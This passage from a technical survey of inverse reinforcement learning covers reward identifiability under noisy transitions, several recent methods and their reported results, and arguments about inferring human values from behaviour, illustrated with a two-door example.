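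The theorem requires a state-only reward, deterministic transitions, a decomposable environment, and training that reaches a policy identical to the expert's. Kang shows that the guarantee fails if any one of these conditions is missing. The last is easy to overlook, but until the learner's policy matches the expert's, the score partly reflects the learner's own shortcomings.

### Why transition noise breaks it

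At the two doors, with no discounting, the score for reaching A is $g(\text{start}) + h(A) - h(\text{start})$ whether the expert goes left or right, because the formula doesn't depend on the direction. But going left is the better choice for an expert who wants A. If reaching A is worth 5 and the inverse temperature is 1, the scores should be $\log 0.88 = -0.13$ for left and $\log 0.12 = -2.13$ for right.

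The formula also scores going left differently depending on whether the expert reaches A or B, although the expert made the same choice both times. So the discriminator's score depends only on luck, when it should depend only on the decision.

The problem would remain even if the learner's policy already matched the expert's. The best score for each door would then be a compromise between −0.13 and −2.13, so the two scores would differ by at most 2. A policy trained on those scores would go left at most 69% of the time, whereas matching the expert's 88% would require a difference of 5. The next round of training would therefore move the policy away from the expert's, and more demonstrations wouldn't prevent this.

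Kang traces the problem to the optimistic 2008 maximum entropy distribution, from which Fu and colleagues derive their discriminator.

With noisy transitions, a state-only $g$ can't fit the expert. Allowing $g$ to depend on the action would remove the mismatch, because the learner could set $h$ to zero and $g(s,a)$ to $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, which fits perfectly whatever the noise. But this is the "do what the expert did" reward again. It won't transfer to new dynamics, so the method loses the guarantee that made it attractive.

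### Adding the transition probabilities to the score

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, replace the potential of the state that happened to follow with an average over the states that could have followed. Their learner estimates the transition probabilities $\hat p$ from its own experience and uses the score

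$$f(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat p(s' \mid s,a)\,\phi(s') - \phi(s).$$

At the two doors, setting $\phi(A)$ to 5 and $\phi(B)$ to 0 now adds 3.5 to the score for left and 1.5 to the score for right. The difference of 2 is correct and no longer depends on which door the expert reached.

The experiments used simulated robots in MuJoCo, with random noise (standard deviation 0.5) added at each step. The table shows the best average scores on three tasks. Discriminator Actor-Critic (DAC) is an adversarial method that reuses earlier experience but has no shaping term. Adversarial IRL received ten times as much training as DAC or the new method.

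| Task | Demonstrations | Expert | Adversarial IRL | DAC | Zhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 10 | 3,109 | 1,171 | 101 | 2,509 |
| Walking | 1,000 | 3,269 | 3,051 | 3,531 | 3,498 |
| Running (cheetah) | 10 | 1,567 | 464 | 10 | 889 |
| Running (cheetah) | 1,000 | 1,114 | 709 | 1,046 | 1,163 |
| Hopping | 10 | 1,786 | 2,092 | 1,000 | 2,408 |
| Hopping | 1,000 | 1,516 | 2,744 | 2,007 | 2,859 |

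The advantage is largest with few demonstrations. The method also beat a version of adversarial IRL on two Atari games that sometimes repeat the previous action, scoring 323 against 148 on Space Invaders and 14,400 against 1,200 on BattleZone. Without added noise, it performed about as well as the alternatives on most tasks, but it scored 6,510 on the cheetah task, compared with 10,102 for DAC. Zhan and colleagues suggest that their transition model was too inaccurate for the cheetah's complicated movements.

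It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the new score, because the method also trains on trajectories generated by its transition model. Those trajectories are not the main reason for the improvement, since removing them lowered the hopping result only from 2,799 to 2,695. The most direct test would be to run the same learner with the actual next state in place of the average, but the experiments don't include this.

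These scores also measure performance only in the environment where the demonstrations took place, where a learner can do well with any reward in the shaping family. No experiment tests whether the reward transfers to new dynamics, and since $R$ can depend on the action, there is little reason to expect it to. Kang notes that averaging over next states makes the score compatible with random transitions, but that the learner still needs either an anchor or varied enough transitions to identify the reward.

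Zhan and colleagues do prove a bound on how far an error in the transition model can affect the reward. If the model's error is at most $\epsilon$, then for any reward that explains the expert under the true dynamics, some reward that explains the expert under the estimated ones differs from it by at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,|S|\,\epsilon\,R_{\max},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states and $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward. With 100 states, an error of 0.01 and the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiments, the bound is 99 times the largest reward. It guarantees that the error vanishes as the model becomes perfect, but little else. Nor does it imply that training will find the nearby reward, rather than another member of the family.

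### Acting on a partly identified reward

A robot may have to act before anyone can settle which reward is right. Most methods pick one reward that fits and plan as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping the whole set of rewards that fit, which they call the feasible set $\mathcal{R}$, and choosing the option $x$ whose worst possible loss is smallest:

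$$\min_x \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} L(r,x).$$

Here $L(r,x)$ is how much worse $x$ is than the best option if $r$ is the true reward. Suppose only the door reward and the direction reward are feasible, and the robot faces the swapped doors. Going left loses 0.4 under the door reward, and going right loses 0.4 under the direction reward. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 0.2 under either reward, so that is the robust choice.

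Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest achievable worst-case loss, here 0.2, the uninformativeness of the data for the task. It would be zero at the original doors, because both rewards favour going left. A designer can use this value to check whether the ambiguity matters for a particular use, and collect more data only if it does.

The approach assumes that the true reward is in the feasible set, which requires a correct model of how the expert chooses. Lazzati and Metelli also deliberately make no assumptions about how probable each reward is. If the learner had good reason to believe that 90% of experts at such doors care about doors and only 10% about directions, going right would have an expected loss of 0.04, and tossing a coin would be a poor choice. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, covers only the problem of judging how much the expert would prefer one policy to another, and they tested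 it in one small, illustrative experiment.

### How many demonstrations are needed

Identifiability concerns what a learner could infer about a reward from unlimited demonstrations. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies how quickly a learner approaches the best answer as the number of demonstrations $n$ grows. It compares two ways to fit a reward. Maximum likelihood chooses the reward that makes the expert's actions most probable. Min-max IRL, the basis of maximum causal entropy and GAIL, chooses the reward under which the expert's total reward in the demonstrations falls least short of what the best policy would achieve.

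With unlimited data the two give the same answer, and when each action has one certain result they also agree on any finite set of demonstrations. Random transitions separate them. With an inverse temperature of 1, the two losses for a single trajectory differ by

$$\sum_t \Big( V(s_{t+1}) - \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s_t,a_t)\,V(s') \Big),$$

which adds up how much better each next state was than the expert could have expected. This is a measure of luck. It averages to zero over many demonstrations, but not over a few, and min-max IRL includes it in the fit while maximum likelihood does not. Matching observed feature averages has the same weakness.

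Suppose the only unknown is how much the expert wants door A, and the true value is 5. Judging by the variance of each estimate, a learner that fits how often the expert reached A needs about 13 times as many demonstrations as one that fits how often the expert went left. However, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that min-max IRL is a convex problem, so a program that keeps improving its answer won't get stuck at a wrong one. Maximum likelihood is not convex in general when transitions are random, and they consider it unclear whether it can be computed efficiently. So although maximum likelihood ignores luck, it may be harder to use.

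Their main result is that, for min-max IRL, the squared error in the reward shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The gap between the learner's predictions and the best its rewards allow, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, shrinks at the same rate. Ten times as many demonstrations therefore cut both to about a tenth. Earlier guarantees for IRL were in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the same reduction would have required a hundred times as many. The result assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner can find the best policy for any weights. It does not assume that the demonstrations cover every state, or that any choice of weights describes the expert exactly.

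The faster rate doesn't reduce the ambiguity from potential shaping. It applies to errors in the weights measured by their effect on the expert's behaviour, so an error that doesn't change behaviour counts as zero. A learner could therefore satisfy the guarantee by converging quickly to the direction reward.

### Choosing where to watch the expert

To find the right reward, the learner has to see the expert act in other environments, and some environments are far more informative than others. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environment for each demonstration from a fixed list. This is practical when changing the environment is easier than getting more of the expert's time. A robotics laboratory, for instance, can easily change an object's weight or friction, but needs a skilled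 operator for every demonstration.

The learner begins by trying each environment in turn until it has a reasonable estimate of the reward. It then calculates, for each environment $P$, a matrix $H_P$ that describes how strongly the expert's behaviour there would respond to a small change in each part of the reward. If $H$ is the sum of these matrices over the demonstrations so far, the learner picks the environment with the largest

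$$\big\| H^{-1/2}\, H_P\, H^{-1/2} \big\|.$$

This number is large when an environment would reveal something that earlier demonstrations have left uncertain. Where the demonstrations have revealed nothing, the inverse doesn't exist, and the method uses a generalised version. After many attempts at the original doors, for example, the learner knows $\ell + 0.4d$ accurately but knows little about how it divides between direction and door. The rule would then favour the swapped doors over the completely random ones, and both over doors that slip slightly less often.

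Villin and colleagues prove that the loss from planning with the learned reward, in the worst of the available environments, shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is now the number of rounds of demonstrations. This rate doesn't depend on the number of environments. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. An earlier method by Buening and colleagues also designed environments to reveal the reward, but it had no such guarantees.

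The guarantee depends on the strong assumptions that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that it is the same in every environment, and that the expert is soft-optimal with a known inverse temperature. If the assumed temperature is wrong, the results still hold, with an additional error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the assumed behaviour. In theory, the length of the first phase also grows with the fourth power of the trajectory's length, so doubling the trajectory's length could require 16 times as much initial data. Villin and colleagues consider this too pessimistic, and a much shorter first phase worked well in their experiments.

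Transition noise affects the guarantee through a number that compares the variation in the expert's results with how much those results reveal. For the two doors, when only the value of A is unknown, this number is about 13, compared with 1 if outcomes were certain. Counting doors is less efficient than counting choices by the same factor.

The learner can also choose only among the environments it has. The guarantee extends to other dynamics, but with an error that no amount of data can remove. For example, if both directions led to door C equally often in every available environment, the learner would never discover how much the expert valued C. A robot sent to a building where one direction usually led to C would have to guess whether to go that way.

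## Unknown transition probabilities and mistaken experts

Most of the calculations so far assume that the learner and the expert both know the transition probabilities. In practice, the learner may not know these probabilities, or the expert may be wrong about them. A learner who sees enough attempts can estimate them by counting how often going left leads to door A. But these counts don't show what a mistaken expert believes will happen, and the expert chooses according to those beliefs.

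Suppose one expert wants door A and correctly believes that going left leads there 70% of the time. Another wants door B and wrongly believes that going left leads to B 70% of the time. With an inverse temperature of 5, both go left with probability 0.88. Both reach A 70% of the time when they go left, so no number of recorded attempts can distinguish the two experts.

The table shows what a learner should conclude after an expert goes left and reaches B, depending on who knows where the doors lead.

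| Who knows where the doors lead | Probability that the expert wants A |
|---|---|
| Both the learner and the expert | 0.88 |
| Only the expert | 0.35 |
| Only the learner | 0.50 |

In the second row, the learner thinks that the original probabilities and their reverse are equally likely. The expert's arrival at B suggests that left leads to B, and an expert who knew that would have gone left to reach B. The outcome is therefore evidence about the goal, even though the learner saw the action. A learner who saw only the arrival would also get 0.35, because the direction alone is not evidence about the goal when the learner doesn't know where it leads.

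In the third row, the expert is equally likely to believe the original probabilities or their reverse. More attempts would help the learner in the second row, who would eventually discover that left usually leads to A, but not the learner in the third row. Even if 90% of experts know where the doors lead, watching one repeatedly go left can only raise the probability that the expert wants A towards 0.90.

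### When the learner doesn't know the dynamics

A learner could first estimate the transition probabilities by counting outcomes, and then infer the reward as usual. But experts avoid bad actions, so their demonstrations contain few examples of what those actions do. This avoidance is also evidence, because an expert who never takes an action probably has a reason to avoid it.

In 2016, Herman and colleagues proposed a method that uses both kinds of evidence to estimate the reward and the dynamics together. As Benac, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, describe the objective, the learner looks for parameters $\theta$ that maximise

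$$\sum_{(s,a,s')} \Big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) + \log p_\theta(s' \mid s,a)\Big].$$

The first term measures how well the parameters explain the expert's choices, and the second measures how well they explain the states that followed. The estimated transition probabilities appear in both terms because they also determine the action values on which the choices are based.

Joint estimation can leave the goal uncertain if the learner misses some outcomes. Suppose a learner knows that going left leads to A 70% of the time, but a wall hides what happens when the expert goes right. The expert goes left 88% of the time. Someone who wants A would do this if going right led to A 30% of the time, but someone who wants B would go left 82% of the time if going right always led to A. The learner would need about 310 attempts to separate these explanations from the expert's choices alone, with expected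 log-odds equivalent to 99 to 1. If the first explanation is correct, seeing a few of the hidden arrivals would be enough, because most would be at B, which the second explanation rules out.

Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2013), in *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, avoid estimating the transition probabilities at all. Their first algorithm assumes that the reward and the action values are both weighted sums of known features. For every recorded step, the value of the action should be close to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state and action that came next. Fitting this relation to all the steps at once gives a fixed matrix $C$ that converts reward weights into value weights:

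$$w_Q = C\,w_R.$$

The learner then looks for the reward weights that make the expert's actions most likely, assuming the expert chooses actions by a softmax rule. If the prior over the weights is uniform, every local maximum is also a global maximum, so a search can't get stuck at a worse one.

The fit averages over the recorded next states, so chance outcomes affect it less as demonstrations accumulate, but they can still mislead the learner in a small sample. If the only two recorded attempts to go left both reached B, the learner would estimate that going left is worthless to someone who wants A.

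The second algorithm is even simpler because it fits the action values directly to the expert's choices without computing a reward. At the two doors, it could learn that left is worth 0.4 more than right without learning anything about the doors. Like the direction reward in the previous section, those values would be wrong if someone swapped the doors.

Tossou and Dimitrakakis tested both algorithms on blackjack, noughts and crosses, and a 32-by-32 grid where 30% of moves failed and went in a random direction. They compared the algorithms with methods that knew the dynamics. In blackjack, the first algorithm beat all of these methods. On the grid, the second did slightly better than the rest when there were few demonstrations. In noughts and crosses, both learned to beat a random opponent more effectively than the expert did, because the expert's cautious strategy was designed for a perfect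 opponent.

All three tests involve chance, which makes them more informative here than most. But they measure performance only in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations, so they don't show whether the learner found the right reward.

### Knowing what an action was meant to do

A learner may know what each action is meant to do without knowing how often it succeeds. For example, the command "forward" is meant to move a robot forward, but its wheels sometimes slip. *Multi-Robot Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Occlusion with State Transition Estimation* (Bogert and Doshi, 2015) uses this knowledge in a version of the earlier patrol problem with two patrollers. For each state and action, the hidden robot watching them knows the intended next state but not the probability of reaching it.

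A learner that only partly knows the transition probabilities can still infer a lot about the expert's goal. Suppose a learner at the two doors knows that going left is meant to lead to A and going right to B, but knows only that the slip probability is between 0 and 0.5, with every value equally likely. If it sees the expert go left, it should give A a probability of 0.86, almost as high as the 0.88 it would give if it knew that the slip probability was 0.3. If it then sees the expert arrive at B, the probability falls to 0.79, because missing the intended door suggests that the doors are unreliable, and under softmax choice an expert chooses less carefully when they are. Arriving at A would instead raise the probability to 0.89.

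The patrolling robots spend much of their time out of sight, so the observer can't count slips in every part of the building. Bogert and Doshi therefore break each action into components, such as the left wheel turning correctly, the right wheel turning correctly, the robot finding its way, and the floor not causing a slip. An action succeeds only if all its components do:

$$P(\text{intended next state} \mid s,a) = \prod_{k} P(\text{component } k \text{ works}).$$

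For example, suppose the only components are the wheels. Moving forward needs both wheels and succeeds 81% of the time, while turning left needs only the right wheel and succeeds 90% of the time. Each wheel must then work 90% of the time, so the observer can predict that turning right will also succeed 90% of the time, even if it has never seen a patroller turn right.

Often the observations fit many combinations of component probabilities, and the observer then chooses the one with the highest total entropy. If it had seen only the forward movements, it would infer that the wheels were equally unreliable. This is a sensible default, but it would be wrong for a robot with one faulty wheel.

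In simulation, the observer predicted the patrollers' actions more accurately when it could see more of the building or watch for longer. It got past the patrollers unseen in up to 60% of runs. The comparison method, which was given the patrollers' rewards and had to learn only their transitions, served as an upper bound.

The same problem arises in continuous control, where a driver may intend to turn the wheel by ten degrees but turn it by twelve. Xu, Gao and Hsu (2022), in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that each executed command equals the intended one plus random noise. They want to learn a cost function, the negative of a reward, that explains the intended commands, although the demonstrations record only the states.

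Their learner needs a simulator that it can restart from any state, but it doesn't need the equations behind the simulator. At each point it simulates many random sequences of commands over a short horizon. It gives each sequence $V$ a weight based on the formula

$$P(V) \propto P_0(V)\,e^{-S(V)/\lambda},$$

where $P_0(V)$ is the probability of the sequence if the commands were pure noise, $S(V)$ is the total cost of the states it passes through, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the expert avoids costly states. The learner compares these simulated states with the expert's and adjusts the cost function to bring them closer. It then moves forward one step and repeats the process.

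The table shows each method's score as a fraction of the expert's, with and without strong control noise. The competing method f-IRL learns by matching how often the expert visits each state.

| Task | Noise | Xu and colleagues | f-IRL | Adversarial IRL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping | None | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Hopping | Strong | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Walking | None | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
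| Walking | Strong | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Four-legged robot | None | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Four-legged robot | Strong | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The new method does about as well as f-IRL without noise and better with it. Xu and colleagues also learned cost functions without noise and then used them to train policies in noisy environments. On the walking task, the new method kept 69% of the noise-free expert's score under strong noise, compared with 22% for f-IRL. On the four-legged task it kept only 15%, but much of that drop came from the difficulty of the task, since the original expert's score fell by 96% under strong noise.

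The formula weights the executed commands, noise included, so a sequence gains weight when the noise happens to help. The scores don't measure this weakness. The 2008 maximum entropy model also gives more weight to lucky outcomes. For a single step with a bowl-shaped cost, the formula predicts less scatter in the executed commands than the noise would actually cause. Xu and colleagues derive an extension for random dynamics that first averages the cost over that randomness, which avoids rewarding lucky outcomes of the environment. They leave testing it to future work, and in all their experiments the control noise is the only randomness after the expert's choice.

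### From the world's behaviour to the expert's beliefs

If a learner already knows the reward, it can use the expert's choices to find out about the world. Benac and colleagues do this with medical records, where a doctor's aim of stabilising a patient's blood pressure is clearer than the effect of each drug. They assume that any action the expert takes in a state is better, by at least some margin $\epsilon$, than every action the expert never takes there:

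$$Q(s,a_{\text{taken}}) - Q(s,a_{\text{not taken}}) \ge \epsilon.$$

Actions the expert takes in the same state must have values within $\epsilon$ of one another. Benac and colleagues prefer this to softmax choice because doctors often regard several treatments as equally reasonable and avoid others altogether, without ranking the treatments within either group. Many sets of transition probabilities satisfy the constraints, so the method samples from them and tracks the remaining uncertainty.

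In the two-door example, suppose an expert who is known to want A always goes left, and left leads to A 70% of the time. With a margin of 0.1, the learner can infer that going right leads to A at most 60% of the time, although nobody has tried it.

This inference depends on the expert's beliefs being correct. If a doctor mistakenly believes that a useful drug is dangerous and avoids it, the learner will also conclude that the drug is dangerous, because the doctor's choices show only what the doctor believes the drug does.

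Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, interpret choices in this second way. Their learner first watches an expert perform tasks with known rewards, to find out how the expert believes the world works. It then uses those beliefs to infer what the expert wants in other tasks.

Let $b(s' \mid s,a)$ be the probability that the expert assigns to each next state. For a known reward $r_i$ on task $i$, the expert's action values satisfy the soft Bellman equations with $b$ in place of the true transition probabilities:

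$$Q_i(s,a) = \sum_{s'} b(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\big].$$

The learner looks for beliefs $b$ that make the expert's actions as likely as possible across all the known tasks. It ignores the actual outcomes of those actions, because the expert chose each action based on the outcome they expected. In practice, the learner represents the values and beliefs with separate parameters and adds a penalty when they violate the equation.

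One known task may not be enough to infer what the expert believes each action does. If the expert always heads for the same target, the learner can explain every action by assuming the expert thinks all actions lead straight there. Several tasks with different targets rule this out. Reddy and colleagues also try a prior that limits the expert's beliefs to outcomes that some action could really produce. This suits someone who has mixed up the buttons on a controller, because they expect one button to do what another really does.

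In the two-door example, the learner can infer an unknown goal much better after watching the expert do a few tasks with known goals. Suppose the expert is equally likely to believe the original probabilities or their reverse. Without any known tasks, a step to the left gives the learner no information about the goal. If the learner first asks the expert to reach A and sees it step left once, a later step to the left with an unknown goal gives A a probability of 0.79. After three such steps with a known goal, that probability is back to 0.88.

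### Tests of learned beliefs

Reddy and colleagues first tested their method on simulated users. On a seven-by-seven grid, the users were wrong about what each button did. The learner recovered their beliefs more accurately when it had demonstrations from more tasks, and when the users mixed up the buttons in the same way everywhere on the grid. In another test, a simulated user kept overshooting the target because it steered a moving point as if inertia did not exist. The learner correctly inferred this belief.

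They then used the grid to test whether a learner could infer rewards from such misguided behaviour. Maximum causal entropy IRL failed when it assumed the users knew the real dynamics, but it recovered accurate rewards when it used the learned beliefs. A variant of the method by Herman and colleagues, which estimated rewards and beliefs together, did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

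In the user study, 12 participants played Lunar Lander, a game in which players land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in any of nine places, which gave the learner nine tasks with known goals. Each participant played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, in an order that varied between participants. Unassisted players often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity. According to the learner's estimates, their actions were better suited to a slower version of the game.

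The assistant had no information about where the flags were. Whenever a player pressed a button, it computed where the spacecraft would have gone next in the slower game and chose the real action that came closest to that result. With the assistant, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often, and both differences were highly significant. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

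These results show that the inferred physics was useful, but they don't prove that the players believed in it. The assistance also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which would help anyone with slow reactions, whatever they believed. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people who know the real dynamics may still plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. They tested the inference of unknown rewards only in simulation, not with players. The game's physics is deterministic, so the study can't show whether the method would recover mistaken beliefs about probabilities.

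The method assumes that beliefs stay fixed, which is reasonable for someone who has practised with a system and still finds it confusing. Experts who learn from their mistakes need a different model, but their behaviour reveals more about their goals. Suppose an expert wants B and is initially 90% sure that left usually leads there. After going left ten times and reaching A on seven of them, an expert who updates by Bayes' rule will think the reverse is more likely, and will go right next time with probability 0.74. An expert who wanted A would have no reason to switch. The learner can therefore use the outcomes to help explain a change in behaviour, although they are uninformative when the expert's beliefs stay fixed.

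### Preferences and beliefs in economics

Economists face the same problem when they infer what people want from their decisions about cars, jobs or savings. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and concludes that behaviour alone is not enough to determine both preferences and beliefs. With 100 states and five actions, the learner would have to infer 49,500 independent numbers describing the expert's beliefs about transitions, as well as the reward, from a policy that supplies only 400.

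The usual solution is to assume rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the true transition probabilities. A researcher can then estimate the probabilities from outcomes and treat them as the expert's beliefs. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. In the two-door example, it would replace the 0.50 in the third row of the earlier table with 0.88, and the extra confidence would come entirely from the assumption.

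Sometimes the reward is easier to guess than the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study by Anderson and colleagues of where professional tennis players aim their serves. The server presumably wants to win the game, so the researchers could set the reward to 1 for winning and 0 for losing. With this reward and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could infer how players thought each direction of serve would affect their chances. Reddy and colleagues take the same approach with known tasks, using the experimenter's instructions in place of the rules of tennis.

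### Recognising the goals of biased experts

A learner that only has to recognise goals may not need to know why an expert behaves oddly. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of a person who walks either to a grocery shop in the northeast or to work in the southeast. The walk to the shop is the same length whether the person goes north or east first, but the person likes to go north first, through a park. A recogniser that expects only efficient routes will learn nothing about the destination if the person sets off to the east. If the recogniser knows that the person goes east first on 10% of trips to the shop and 50% of trips to work, it can give work a probability of 83%.

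One method learns a separate policy for each candidate goal by imitating demonstrations labelled with that goal. Given a new, incomplete trajectory, it picks the goal whose policy comes closest to the observed actions. It needs no planner, and it treats the expert's habits as evidence about the goal instead of noise.

In one test, simulated agents on a small grid made pointless turns before every action. With six possible goals and 30% of the trajectory visible, a version that simply copied actions had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.84, while GRAQL, which learns action values from rewards, scored 0.57. With two possible goals and 10% of the trajectory visible, GRAQL scored slightly higher, at 0.83 to 0.80. Elhadad and colleagues report that when agents consistently preferred certain routes, their method was almost always correct and GRAQL performed about as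 well as guessing.

The method could learn the quirks in the test demonstrations because the training demonstrations had the same ones. It also needs accurate labels. If the labels record where people ended up rather than where they meant to go, a learner will repeat the errors of hindsight relabelling.

Imitation can account for mistaken beliefs without identifying them. Suppose people who want A usually go right because they are wrong about where the doors lead. A learner trained on attempts labelled with their goals will treat going right as evidence for A. But it doesn't model their mistake, so it will infer the wrong goal if they find out where the doors lead and start going left. It also can't help them reach A more often, since it has only learned to predict what they do.

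### Is unlimited data enough?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that goal inference is hard even with unlimited data because predicting people is different from helping them. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, he imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The learner must use this table to work out, at least approximately, what the person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem" and argues that it is still far from solved.

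His argument starts from the purpose of the inference. A learner that only has to match an expert can aim for the most accurate model of the expert's behaviour, but a perfectly accurate model also reproduces the expert's mistakes. To do better than the expert, the learner has to decide which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. It can't decide this from the model's accuracy, because a model can predict an action perfectly without showing whether the person would be better off not taking it.

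For example, the two-door expert's occasional steps to the right may be mistakes, or the expert may have private reasons for them. A robot acting for the expert should always go left if the steps are mistakes, but doing so would overrule the expert if there are private reasons for them.

Christiano also doubts that simple models of error can describe people. Softmax choice models a person as a rational agent with some noise added, whereas human decisions come from many interacting processes shaped by evolution. The brain might turn out to be optimising for reproductive success, which is not what anyone wants a helpful machine to pursue. Progress in cognitive science might also show that there is no well-defined answer to what the brain is optimising.

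He accepts that goal inference works in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of error is roughly right. He is much less hopeful about designing a city or running a company. Most experiments in this field use mazes, simulated robots and taxi routes, so their success is compatible with his argument.

In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is not enough to separate their values from their irrationality. In the two-door example, an expert who wants A and has an inverse temperature of 5 goes left 88% of the time. So does an expert who wants B and has an inverse temperature of −5, meaning they usually choose the worse action for their own goal. Turning one explanation into the other takes only two changes of sign, so neither is much simpler.

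The "do what the expert did" reward from the previous section gives a third explanation, which is hardly longer than a description of the behaviour itself. A true account of a real person's values and biases would probably be much longer, so a learner that always chose the shortest explanation might reject the true one.

Reddy and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's analysis to support their finding that estimating rewards and beliefs at the same time works badly, but the two arguments are about different problems. More data or a better search might improve the poor result in the grid, while the explanations above would still fit equally well after an infinite number of attempts.

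### What could settle the question

The learner therefore needs information that the demonstrations don't contain, and one source is tasks with known goals. If an experimenter asks the expert to reach A, an expert who usually chooses the worse action will tend to go right, and so will one who has mixed up the doors. Either way, the learner discovers how this person's actions relate to their goals. It then has to assume that the expert accepted the task and makes the same kinds of mistake when pursuing their own goals. Both assumptions are plausible in a game like Lunar Lander, but it would be harder to find a task with a known goal that resembles designing a city.

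Changing the environment can also help, as it did in separating the door reward from the direction reward, but this assumes that the expert knows about each change. If someone secretly swaps the doors, an expert who wants A will keep going left, just like an expert who only likes going left. A learner that assumes the expert knows about the swap would need only about three attempts to become 99% sure that an expert who wants A only likes going left. The experimenter should tell the expert about the change or give them time to discover it.

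The learner could also ask the expert where they think each door usually leads. Suppose the expert is equally likely to be right about the doors or to have them reversed, and people describe such beliefs correctly 90% of the time. If the expert says that left usually leads to A and then goes left, the probability that they want A is 0.80, compared with 0.50 without the question. Asking the expert what they want would be more direct.

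Christiano's argument applies even if the learner can ask questions. His imaginary table already includes the person's answer to every possible question, and the learner still has to decide which answers are honest, well informed and carefully considered. This is easy for a question about doors but much harder for a question about what kind of city people want, since their answers may depend on the wording or on consequences they haven't thought about.

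All these remedies depend on some assumption about how people's behaviour relates to what they want, but the assumption can be fairly weak. For the two doors, it is enough to assume that 90% of experts know where the doors lead and that they choose with an inverse temperature of about 5. One step to the left then gives A a probability of 0.80. Armstrong and Mindermann object to relying on simplicity alone, which doesn't rule out such assumptions. A learner can also test the assumptions in a narrow domain by watching people whose goals it already knows and counting how often they choose the better door.
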